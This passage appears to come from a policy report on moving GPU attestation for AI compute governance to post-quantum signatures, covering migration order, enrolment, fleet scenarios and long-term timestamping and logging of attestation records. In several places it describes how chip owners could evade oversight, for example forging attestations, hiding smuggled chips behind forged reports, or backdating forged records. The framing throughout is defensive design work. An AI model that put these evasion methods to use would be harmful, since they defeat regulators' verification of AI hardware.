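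| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 network cards | Post-quantum and traditional, subject to part number | For NVIDIA to confirm; SPDM 1.1 and 1.2 have no post-quantum codes | Signing firmware, certificates and SPDM version |
| AMD EPYC 9006 processors | Includes LMS | Probably ECDSA on P-384 | Signing firmware and certificates |
| Recent Intel processors | LMS or XMSS for low-level firmware | ECDSA on P-256 in Intel's original report format | Quoting Enclave and provisioning key |

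The table doesn't cover Google's TPUs or AMD's Instinct GPUs, and an inspector would need the same details from Google and AMD before planning a migration. NVIDIA advertises third-generation confidential computing for its Rubin platform, but that doesn't mean Rubin's attestation keys are post-quantum.

Long design cycles make these gaps slow to close. Orrin says that an Intel processor takes about five years to reach the market and that its design is locked about two years before launch. The circuits of a processor due in 2028 would therefore be fixed by the end of 2026.

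The verifier's own certificates need an entry as well. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* reproduces the certificate for a key that signs reference values for an older network card, the ConnectX-7. The certificate uses P-384 and is valid until the end of 2039, so a regulator that waited for old certificates to expire would still be accepting this one four years after NIST's final cut-off.

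### The migration in seven steps

Suppose the inventory shows that a GPU's manufacturer can add ML-DSA-87 through a firmware update. The regulator and manufacturer should then proceed in this order:

1. Update the verifiers. They need code for ML-DSA, the new root certificate and reference values for the new firmware. They continue to accept ECDSA.
2. Update the chip's firmware, and use an ordinary ECDSA attestation to confirm that the new version is running.
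3. Have the chip create an ML-DSA key pair that will survive later updates.
4. Certify the new public key while the chip's ECDSA key can still be trusted.
5. Require both signatures from that chip in every later attestation.
6. On a published date, stop accepting ECDSA alone from any chip, for attestation or for certifying new keys. The regulator can still ask for it as a second signature.
7. Raise the chip's anti-rollback counter so that it refuses firmware from before the migration.

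In step 4, the chip re-enrols with an enrolment service run by the manufacturer or regulator. The service sends the chip a nonce, and the chip replies with the nonce, its new public key and its firmware measurements. The chip signs the reply with ECDSA to identify itself, and with ML-DSA to prove that it holds the new private key. The service checks the ECDSA certificate chain, confirms that the measurements match the approved firmware, and looks up the serial number to make sure that the chip hasn't already re-enrolled. If the checks pass, the service issues a certificate for the new key, signed with SLH-DSA.

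The firmware check guards against unapproved firmware, which might submit a key that the owner made on a laptop. The serial number check stops anyone who later breaks the ECDSA key from enrolling a second ML-DSA key for the same chip.

The new certificate can be stored alongside the old one. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, keeps a factory certificate in write-protected memory and has extra slots for customers' certificate chains, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A regulator's chain could go in a similar slot. The verifier would still have to accept only certificate chains that lead to the regulator's root, because an owner can also fill an empty slot.

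For step 7, the manufacturer gives each firmware image a version number and signs it with the rest of the image. At boot, the chip compares that number with a counter, often a row of fuses, and rejects the image if the number is lower. Signed firmware raises the counter by programming another fuse, which nobody can undo. NVIDIA already treats rollback as a threat its confidential computing should resist. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that Hopper systems using Secure AI with firmware 1.8.0 or later don't support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

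An owner may leave the counter unchanged, so the attestation report should include its value. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* offers a model. It lists the version value that attestation should show once a processor has the fix, so a verifier can reject anything lower. According to the same bulletin, customers should get the BIOS update from their server's maker, so another company can delay step 2.

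The counter protects only against old firmware that the manufacturer signed, because someone who can forge firmware signatures can give altered firmware any version number. It also doesn't lock the GPU's settings. The Linux kernel documentation describes a separate mechanism for changing some of them, including confidential computing mode, without a firmware update, so the verifier has to check those settings in each report.

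### What fails when steps change places

| Steps out of order | Result |
|---|---|
| Chips get new firmware before verifiers get its reference values | Updated chips fail attestation because nobody recognises their measurements |
| The chip creates its key before the firmware update | If the key depends on firmware measurements, the update changes it and the certificate no longer matches |
| The verifier requires both signatures before the new key has a certificate | Honest chips fail, or the verifier has to accept ML-DSA keys that anyone could have made |
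| The regulator rejects ECDSA before enrolment | The chip has no accepted key with which to identify itself |
| The counter rises before the new firmware is installed | The chip refuses the only firmware it has |
| The counter rises before the new firmware has run reliably | If the firmware has a fault, the chip can't return to the version that worked |
| Enrolment takes place after ECDSA fails | An impostor can obtain a genuine certificate |

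The first mistake is easy to make with any signed code. NVIDIA (2026) announced in February that the start-up code on its ConnectX-9 cards would be signed under a Microsoft certificate authority set up in 2023, replacing one set up in 2011. Customers had to add the new authority to their BIOS and operating system first, or a computer with secure boot might not load the code.

The order of these steps mattered when AMD fixed a flaw, found by Google researchers, that could let an attacker load malicious microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. According to AMD, customers had to install the fix and restart the machine before attestation could show that the fix was in place. A verifier that demanded proof on the day AMD announced the fix would have rejected honest customers who had not yet done both.

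Most of these mistakes cause visible failures, which the regulator can correct by going back a step. Enrolling chips after ECDSA has been broken is much worse because nothing appears to go wrong. An attacker can forge a valid ECDSA signature, and the service will issue a certificate that makes the forged identity trusted under the new algorithm. Rejecting ECDSA the next day doesn't remove that identity. Since a government might keep its attack secret, nobody can be sure when enrolment stops being safe, so the regulator should enrol chips as soon as the software is ready.

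Steps 6 and 7 can be weeks apart. Until the counter rises, an owner can reinstall the old firmware, but the chip then produces only ECDSA signatures, which the verifier rejects. A long delay is risky if the old firmware has a flaw that would let the owner extract the secret behind the new key.

### Signing the order to replace an algorithm

When an algorithm fails, somebody has to send an order specifying which algorithm to drop, which to use instead and which root key to trust. Suppose the regulator signs these orders with ECDSA, and an attacker learns to forge ECDSA signatures. The regulator responds with an order to stop accepting ECDSA. The attacker then sends a later order that cancels it, or that replaces ML-DSA's root key with the attacker's own. Verifiers can't tell which order is real, because both have valid ECDSA signatures.

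The order therefore needs a signature that the same discovery is unlikely to break. An order to replace ML-DSA shouldn't depend on FN-DSA, since both use structured lattices. SLH-DSA is a good choice for every order because it relies only on a hash function, and its 30-kilobyte signature is acceptable on a message sent once in several years. Verifiers have to receive the SLH-DSA public key in step 1, while the regulator still has a trustworthy way to deliver it. Each order should also carry a sequence number, and verifiers should refuse any order with a lower number than the last one they accepted. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an old order that allowed ECDSA.

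An even simpler precaution needs no signature. The regulator picks a random secret for each algorithm and installs the secret's digest in every verifier. To disable an algorithm, the regulator publishes its secret, and each verifier hashes it and compares the result with the stored digest. Nobody can disable the algorithm before then without inverting the hash function or stealing the secret. However, a published secret can only trigger an action the designers chose in advance, such as switching off ECDSA, so it can't introduce an algorithm nobody had thought of.

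Chips receive the order as a firmware update, and Hopper and Blackwell use RSA to check their control processor's firmware. An attack that worked only on elliptic curves would leave that check intact, and NVIDIA might be able to deliver a replacement safely. A quantum computer would threaten both RSA and elliptic curves. On the estimates given earlier, a machine that could break P-384 would probably not be far from breaking 3,072-bit RSA. An attacker could then forge updates that make real chips sign false reports with their new attestation keys. Migrating these GPUs protects them from quantum attack only if NVIDIA can also replace the RSA check and the ROM's own check is strong enough.

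### Telling a chip from an impostor

A GPU that hasn't enrolled when ECDSA fails can no longer use its old key to identify itself remotely. An attacker who has computed the same key can sign anything the GPU can, including a request to enrol. A fresh nonce shows only that the answer is new. To tell the GPU from the attacker, the regulator needs something that the attacker can't compute from public information, such as a spare key that the manufacturer certified at the factory or a secret that the chip shares with the regulator. Without either, someone has to examine the chip.

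One partial exception is a method cryptographers have proposed for Bitcoin wallets, which might also work for some chips. If a chip derived its ECDSA key from an older secret through a one-way function, an attacker who breaks ECDSA can find the key but not the secret. The chip could then use a zero-knowledge proof built from hash functions to show that it knows a secret that produces the public key on record. This requires firmware that can still access the secret. Caliptra's ROM erases the secrets behind its permanent identity before any updatable firmware runs, so Caliptra couldn't use the method for that identity.

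In a physical check, the inspector would read the card's serial number, move the card to the regulator's own computer, install approved firmware, and run a calculation that only a real GPU could finish in the time allowed. The calculation is meant to catch a fake card with a small processor hidden inside. The inspector would then enrol the new key over the direct connection and put a seal on the card. If this takes 15 minutes per card, one inspector can process 32 cards in an eight-hour day.

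### A fleet of 100,000 chips

The following example uses invented shares to show what a cut-off costs. A regulator is responsible for 100,000 GPUs, and on the cut-off date they fall into four groups:

- 70,000 are up to date, with an enrolled ML-DSA key.
- 12,000 are offline, in storage or awaiting repair, and could update later.
- 10,000 are in use but can't produce a post-quantum signature.
- 8,000 are missing. They appear in sales records, but nobody knows where they are.

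The table counts the identities that an attacker could imitate by forging signatures after ECDSA fails, if the owners of the first three groups are honest and the verifier already has a list of every chip's public keys. It doesn't cover forged firmware.

| Verifier's rule | Honest chips rejected | Forgeable identities |
|---|---|---|
| Accept ECDSA alone from any chip | 0 | 100,000 |
| Require both signatures from enrolled chips, accept ECDSA alone from the rest | 0 | 30,000 |
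| The same, but suspend offline and missing chips | 12,000, when they return | 10,000 |
| Require both signatures from every chip | 22,000 | 0 |

As the first row shows, firmware updates alone achieve little, because all 70,000 up-to-date chips remain open to the downgrade described earlier. A list of enrolled chips solves this problem without rejecting any chips.

Suspending the offline and missing chips also causes no immediate disruption, because none of them is attesting. An attacker is least likely to be caught using these chips' identities, because no genuine chip will send a conflicting report. A smuggler could sell 8,000 GPUs abroad and use a laptop to report that they were still in their racks. Once ECDSA has failed, the 12,000 offline chips will need a physical check when they return. If they all returned together, checking them would take 20 inspectors about 19 working days.

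The full cut-off rejects only 10,000 more chips, the ones that can't migrate. These are the hard cases, because their owners have done nothing wrong and the chips are in daily use. But accepting ECDSA from them would leave all 10,000 identities available to an attacker, who could hide a thousand GPUs by using whichever thousand identities were most convenient.

### Thirty days' notice

Suppose that nobody has started migrating when researchers announce a fast attack on P-384, and that the regulator expects the first forgeries in 30 days. The manufacturer needs 14 days to finish the firmware and the verifiers. Operators can then update and enrol 2,500 chips a day without shutting down too much of their computing at once.

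That leaves 16 days, enough for 40,000 chips. Another 30,000 are capable of migrating but miss the deadline. If the regulator had prepared the firmware and verifiers in advance, enrolment could have started on the first day and covered all 70,000 by day 28.

| On the cut-off date | Gradual migration | 30 days, software not ready | 30 days, software ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 70,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
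| Online and updatable, but not enrolled | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Offline | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Unable to migrate | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missing | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Honest chips rejected by a full cut-off | 22,000 | 52,000 | 22,000 |
| Forgeable identities if exceptions continue | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

Because the software was unfinished for two weeks, 30,000 chips did not enrol in time. They can't enrol remotely on day 31, since by then a forger could enrol in their place. Including the offline chips, the regulator has 42,000 chips to examine, which would take the same 20 inspectors about 13 weeks.

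The regulator would face heavy pressure to extend the deadline with more than half of the fleet about to fail, but an extension would make all 60,000 unenrolled identities forgeable. It would be better to let the rejected chips keep running but count them as unverified while they wait for an inspector. The regulator could also reduce the damage by enrolling the largest clusters first, since false reports from those could do the most harm.

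The warning might also come after someone already has the attack, so some of the 40,000 rushed enrolments may be false. If 1% were false, physically checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% were false, the same sample would have about a 25% chance, and the regulator would need to check nearly 3,000 to reach 95%.

This scenario assumes that firmware updates remain trustworthy throughout, which might not be true if the attack came from a quantum computer.

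### Chips that cannot migrate

The 10,000 chips with no post-quantum signature still need another form of evidence or a limit on what they can do. A separate attestation device with its own ML-DSA key could provide that evidence. Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to retrofit one. It could measure a GPU's power use from outside, plug into a spare expansion slot, or replace the server's network card or management controller. They note that each tray of NVIDIA's NVL72 racks has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free. With one device per eight-GPU server, 10,000 chips would need 1,250 devices.

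Such a device can prove its own identity but not the GPU's. The GPU still identifies itself with ECDSA, so an owner could replace it with a computer that forges its signatures. Petrie and Aarne warn that owners can separate retrofitted hardware from an AI chip more easily than built-in hardware, and they suggest enclosing both to make tampering evident. They add that a sophisticated owner might falsify data that passes through other components on its way to the device, and that NVIDIA's current confidential computing prevents outside devices from reading GPU memory directly. An owner might therefore have to give up confidential computing to let the device read that memory directly.

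Power readings are harder to explain away, because an H100 can draw up to 700 watts, far more than it uses when idle. A sealed meter could therefore show that a supposedly unused GPU was under heavy load, but not what it was computing. An external device can provide useful evidence that a chip is present and active, but it is a poor substitute for a signed report on firmware.

Regular inspection is more reliable for checking identity and location. At the same 15 minutes per card, checking all 10,000 cards four times a year would take 1,250 inspector-days, or about six full-time inspectors. This would cost little compared with the GPUs. But inspectors learn little about what a chip did between visits, and a state may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres four times a year.

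Restricting what the chips can do reduces that dependence on reports. The restriction has to be physical, because an owner who can forge attestations could also falsely attest that the chips run only small jobs. If the 10,000 chips are H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, together they could perform 10^25 operations in about a month. That is the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A single eight-GPU server would need about a century. Removing the fast links between servers would therefore make large training runs much harder, although inspectors would also have to check the cabling and ordinary network connections. Owners could still use the chips to run models that fit on one server.

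Replacing the chips is the only remedy that restores full attestation. At an illustrative price of $25,000 a chip, replacing 10,000 would cost $250 million. The regulator would also have to confirm that the old chips were destroyed or sealed. Otherwise, owners could keep running them uncounted alongside the replacements the regulator had paid for.

For chips with only a year or two of useful life left, physical isolation and regular inspection make more sense than early replacement. External devices make sense for chips that will stay in use longer, if the owner accepts a sealed enclosure. If an owner refuses both inspection and isolation, the regulator should require replacement. Until one of these measures is in place, the regulator should assume that each chip is running at full capacity on undeclared work. Every exemption from the new signature rule should list the serial numbers it covers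 and its end date, so that an attacker can't claim it for another chip or keep using it after the old chips are retired.

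## Keeping old attestation records believable

Migrating a chip protects the reports it signs from then on, but not those already in the regulator's archive. Suppose an H100 signs a report with ECDSA in June 2027, the regulator checks, accepts and files it, and an auditor re-examines it in 2040 because of a dispute. The forecast used earlier gives a nearly 30% chance that someone will be able to break ECDSA by then. If so, the signature will no longer show that the chip made the report.

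### Signatures with old dates

An ECDSA signature doesn't show when it was computed. The date is part of the signed message, so a forger who works out the chip's private key in 2040 can sign a report dated 12 June 2027, and it will pass every check that an honest one would. The nonce doesn't expose the forgery, because by then it is only a number in a file, and the forger can make one up.

Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, calls this threat "harvest-now, forge-later". Kao studies audit logs for AI systems in medicine, drug development and finance, where organisations may have to keep records for 10 to 30 years.

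Even specialists can overlook the problem. In April 2026 Werner Koch, the lead developer of the encryption program GnuPG, wrote on its mailing list that post-quantum signatures weren't needed yet, because the claimed threat was to stored encrypted data. Bohm (2026) replied in *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG* that an attacker could later forge a signature on a contract and claim it was signed 25 years earlier. Koch's argument holds for live checks, but archived records are open to the kind of backdated forgery Bohm describes.

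Either side of an inspection could use backdated forgeries to lie. An owner who used 2,000 GPUs for an undeclared training run in 2029 could later forge signed reports that the GPUs were idle. An inspecting country could forge reports of a violation that never happened. The Space Review describes the same danger for satellites, where someone could alter the telemetry of a 2026 manoeuvre and present it in 2032, either to deny the manoeuvre or to invent a hostile one.

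An owner can also disown genuine evidence by saying that anyone could have forged it. This defence only requires public knowledge that somebody has a quantum computer, even if the owner doesn't have one. A break helps forgers while it is secret, because people still believe the signatures, and helps owners deny what their chips reported once it is public. In both cases, an honest owner may be unable to prove its innocence with genuine records.

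### Timestamps and their renewal

The remedy is to collect evidence of a record's existence while its signature is still secure. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service for this. The user hashes the document and sends only the digest to the service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a timestamp. Even if ECDSA is broken later, an auditor who trusts a June 2027 timestamp on the report and the chip's signature can conclude that both existed when only the chip could have made that signature.

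The timestamp is itself a signature, so its algorithm can fail too. Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing it by getting a new timestamp from a stronger system before anyone breaks the old one. Their first version renewed only the old timestamp. If someone later finds two documents with the same digest under the old hash function, both will fit the old timestamp, and renewing that timestamp alone doesn't settle which one is genuine. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) corrected this mistake by having the new timestamp cover the document and the old timestamp together.

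The IETF turned the idea into a standard, RFC 4998, written by Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*. It has two kinds of renewal:

- In a timestamp renewal, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on the result. This is enough when only the signature algorithm is about to fail, and the archive doesn't have to open the records.
- In a hash-tree renewal, the archive hashes every record again with a new hash function, combines the result with a hash of all the record's earlier timestamps, and gets a new timestamp. This is necessary when the old hash function is weakening.

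Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents open-source code that supports both kinds, so a regulator wouldn't have to write its own.

### One record through two renewals

The H100's report might go through the following steps. The weakness in SHA-384 is hypothetical.

| Date | What happens | What the record then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | The GPU signs the report, and a service timestamps the report and signature together | ECDSA and SHA-384 |
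| 2031 | Timestamp renewal, before anyone breaks ECDSA | ML-DSA-87 and SHA-384 |
| 2037 | Hash-tree renewal, after cryptographers find early signs of weakness in SHA-384 | SLH-DSA and SHA3-512 |

In 2040 the auditor checks the timestamps from newest to oldest. The third timestamp is still secure, so it shows that the report and the first two timestamps existed in 2037. Nobody could forge ML-DSA signatures in 2037, so the second timestamp is genuine and shows that the first existed in 2031. Nobody could forge ECDSA signatures in 2031, so the first timestamp is genuine and shows that the report and the chip's signature existed in June 2027. Under the standard, each timestamp must still be valid when the archive gets the next one, and the last must be valid when the auditor checks it.

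Suppose the archive misses the 2031 renewal, somebody breaks ECDSA in 2034, and the archive gets its ML-DSA timestamp in 2035. That timestamp is valid, but it shows only that the report, the chip's signature and the first timestamp existed in 2035. By then, a forger could have made all three. The record can no longer show that it dates from 2027 or that a chip signed it. No later timestamp can fix this, and every other record that relied on the same service has the same problem.

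A secret break could do the same damage even if the regulator met every deadline. If a government had secretly broken ECDSA in 2030, the 2031 renewal would have been too late. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two sets of timestamps on each record, from different services that use different signature algorithms and hash functions. A regulator can also avoid the 2031 deadline by using SLH-DSA for the first timestamp.

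The archive has to keep both the report and everything needed to check it, because an auditor who has only the report can check its signature but not whether the firmware was acceptable in 2027. For an NVIDIA GPU, the archive also needs the certificate chain, NVIDIA's response on whether it had revoked any of the certificates, and the reference values for that driver and firmware. NVIDIA may no longer offer the services that provide the revocation status and reference values in 2040. The same timestamp should cover the report and all of these records.

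Reports already in an archive also need a timestamp before the algorithm is broken. Census Labs' *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* points out that one timestamp can protect a large batch, and that the EU already regulates companies that preserve signed documents this way.

### One hash for a million reports

Kao compares several ways to protect an existing log. A trusted system can check each old record and sign it again with a post-quantum algorithm. If 10,000 chips attest once a minute, they produce 14.4 million reports a day, and signing each one with ML-DSA-87 would add about 67 gigabytes of signatures a day. Alternatively, the system can combine the records into a Merkle tree and protect only the root, the hash at the top. The daily SLH-DSA signature suggested earlier would then cover every report in the tree.

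A Merkle tree is the tree of paired hashes that LMS uses for its public keys. Here the log puts a hash of each report at the bottom, so changing any report changes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the standard for public logs of website certificates, also has the log put one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

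An inclusion proof shows that a report is in the tree. With four reports, the proof for the third consists of the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor hashes the third report, combines the result with the hash of the fourth, combines that with the combined hash of the first two, and checks that the result matches the published root. Each extra level doubles the number of reports the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. One million reports need 20 levels, so a proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

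A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a log had three reports yesterday and has seven today, and the auditor kept yesterday's root. The log's operator sends four hashes, covering reports one and two, report three, report four, and reports five to seven. The auditor checks that the first two hashes combine to give yesterday's root and that all four give today's. If they do, the operator can't have changed or removed any of the first three reports. For a log of a million reports, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

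Both proofs depend on the auditor having the right root. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log could show different versions of itself to different people, each with valid proofs, and their standard doesn't include a remedy. In a treaty, the operator could show one log to the country under inspection and another to the tribunal. Kao found in a formal analysis that nobody can feasibly produce two different logs with the same root if the hash function and signature scheme are secure, so it is enough to make sure that everyone has the same root.

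Several independent parties should keep their own copies of each day's root. The inspecting country, the inspected country and an international agency would be a good start, because they have no common interest in changing it. If their copies differ, somebody has tampered with one. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily hash in a newspaper, since libraries in many places would preserve it. Petrie and Aarne mention a public blockchain as another way to show that a hash is old.

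Published roots also reduce the need for renewals. Haber and Stornetta noted that when each timestamp includes a hash of earlier ones, the order of events doesn't depend on signatures. A root printed in 2027 would still be good evidence after ECDSA, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA had all failed, as long as the hash function was still secure and enough copies remained.

A root shows only that a report existed by a certain day. To show that the report didn't exist before a certain time, Bayer and colleagues propose including in it something nobody could have predicted. The regulator could do this by hashing the previous day's root with a fresh random number and using the result as the nonce. If it logged the random numbers too, an auditor could place each report between two published roots without relying on the regulator's word.

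### When the hash function fails

Breaking a signature algorithm lets a forger create new records with old dates, but it doesn't change what is in a published tree. A hash failure can undermine the tree itself, and how badly depends on which property fails. A collision attack finds two inputs of the attacker's choice with the same digest, while a second-preimage attack has to match the digest of a record that already exists, which is much harder.

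SHA-1 no longer resists collisions, in which two different files have the same digest, but nobody has shown a practical way to match the digest of an existing file. Barker and colleagues explain that because the digest is 160 bits long, finding a collision should have taken about 2^80 steps and matching a given digest about 2^160. The first attack, in 2005, reduced the work of finding a collision to fewer than 2^80 steps. In 2017 researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, found in about 2^63 steps. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a collision between files whose opening parts they could choose separately.

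An old SHA-1 log can therefore still protect records that were in it before collisions became feasible. But anyone who writes a record after that point could exploit collisions. For example, an owner could prepare two versions of a training log with the same digest, one showing a permitted run and the other a forbidden one, log the digest, and decide later which version to reveal. This would be harder with a live attestation, because the regulator chooses the nonce and the chip signs the result.

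| What fails | What an attacker can do | What remains reliable | How to protect records beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature algorithm | Sign new reports with old dates | Records under published roots | Timestamp renewal |
| Resistance to collisions | Log one digest that fits two records | Records logged before collisions were feasible | Hash-tree renewal |
| Resistance to second preimages | Replace a record that somebody else logged | Records also protected by another hash function | Hash-tree renewal |

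Archivists had twelve years between the first warning about SHA-1 and the first published collision. Renewing a hash tree takes far less time. A year of reports from 10,000 chips comes to about 5.3 billion, or 26 terabytes at an assumed 5 kilobytes each. One processor core hashing 250 megabytes a second would need about 30 hours to process them. The harder requirement is keeping every original record, because an archive that kept only digests cannot hash the records again.

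### False statements and missing reports

A timestamp preserves a false report just as well as a true one. If altered firmware sent approved measurements in 2027, or the owner had already extracted the chip's key, the log will show in 2040 only that the false report dates from 2027. Laurie and colleagues describe the same limit in their logs of website certificates, which make it possible to find a bad certificate but don't stop anyone from issuing one.

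The log is still useful when a flaw is discovered later. If researchers find in 2033 that one firmware version could falsify its measurements, an auditor can identify every report from a chip that claimed to run it. Routine logging also makes selective lying harder. Haber and Stornetta observed that a company often doesn't know which of its documents will become incriminating until long after it wrote them. If it timestamped them all at the time, it can't later rewrite the incriminating ones undetected.

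The tree does not show which reports are missing, so the regulator needs a list of the chips that should report and a schedule to check against. A dishonest regulator could also leave out a report that would clear the owner. To protect the owner, the regulator should return a signed receipt for each report and an inclusion proof once it has published the day's root. An owner with a receipt but no proof can complain that day, while the receipt's signature is still secure.

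### Logging sensitive records without disclosing them

Owners won't want other companies or governments to read detailed records of what their chips were doing. A log can hold digests instead of the records, but a plain digest may not keep a short record secret. Suppose a record gives a chip's serial number, the date and how busy the chip was, as a whole-number percentage. Someone who knows the serial number and date can hash all 101 possibilities in well under a millisecond and see which one matches the digest.

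The owner can prevent this by adding a random 256-bit value to the record before hashing it. The resulting hash is called a commitment. Nobody can test guesses without the random value, and the owner can't substitute a different record without finding a collision. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the record and its random value, and the auditor hashes them and checks the inclusion proof. Each record needs its own random value, so that opening one doesn't expose the others. The number of entries may still reveal how many chips an owner has, but the owner can hide this by adding dummy commitments to reach a fixed daily total.

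Petrie and Aarne describe a version of this for AI training. The hardware would take snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and securely store only their hashes. In an audit, the developer would supply the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how the computation got from one to the next. Developers could keep the records private unless there was an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or release them after a delay, when the secrets in them had lost much of their value.

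An owner can claim to have lost a record, or the random value needed to open its commitment. The commitment shows that the owner logged something but not what it was. The rules should specify in advance that failing to open a commitment counts as a failed inspection, because otherwise a violator could hide incriminating records by claiming to have lost them.

Gondrom and colleagues identify two problems with giving the archive encrypted records. The timestamps cover the exact encrypted data, so the archive can't move to stronger encryption without losing the proof. With some encryption methods, an owner might also be able to produce a second key that decrypts the same data into a different record. Giving the archive a commitment to the unencrypted record instead avoids both problems and lets the owner change how it stores the record at any time.

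With commitments, renewing a hash tree depends on the owner, because only the owner has the records. Before the old hash function fails, the owner has to make a second commitment to each record using the new hash function, and the regulator logs it beside the first. The regulator can't see whether both commitments contain the same record, but whatever the owner reveals later must match both, so an owner who had switched records would be unable to open them. The regulator can't do the renewal itself, so missing the deadline should carry the same penalty as refusing an audit.
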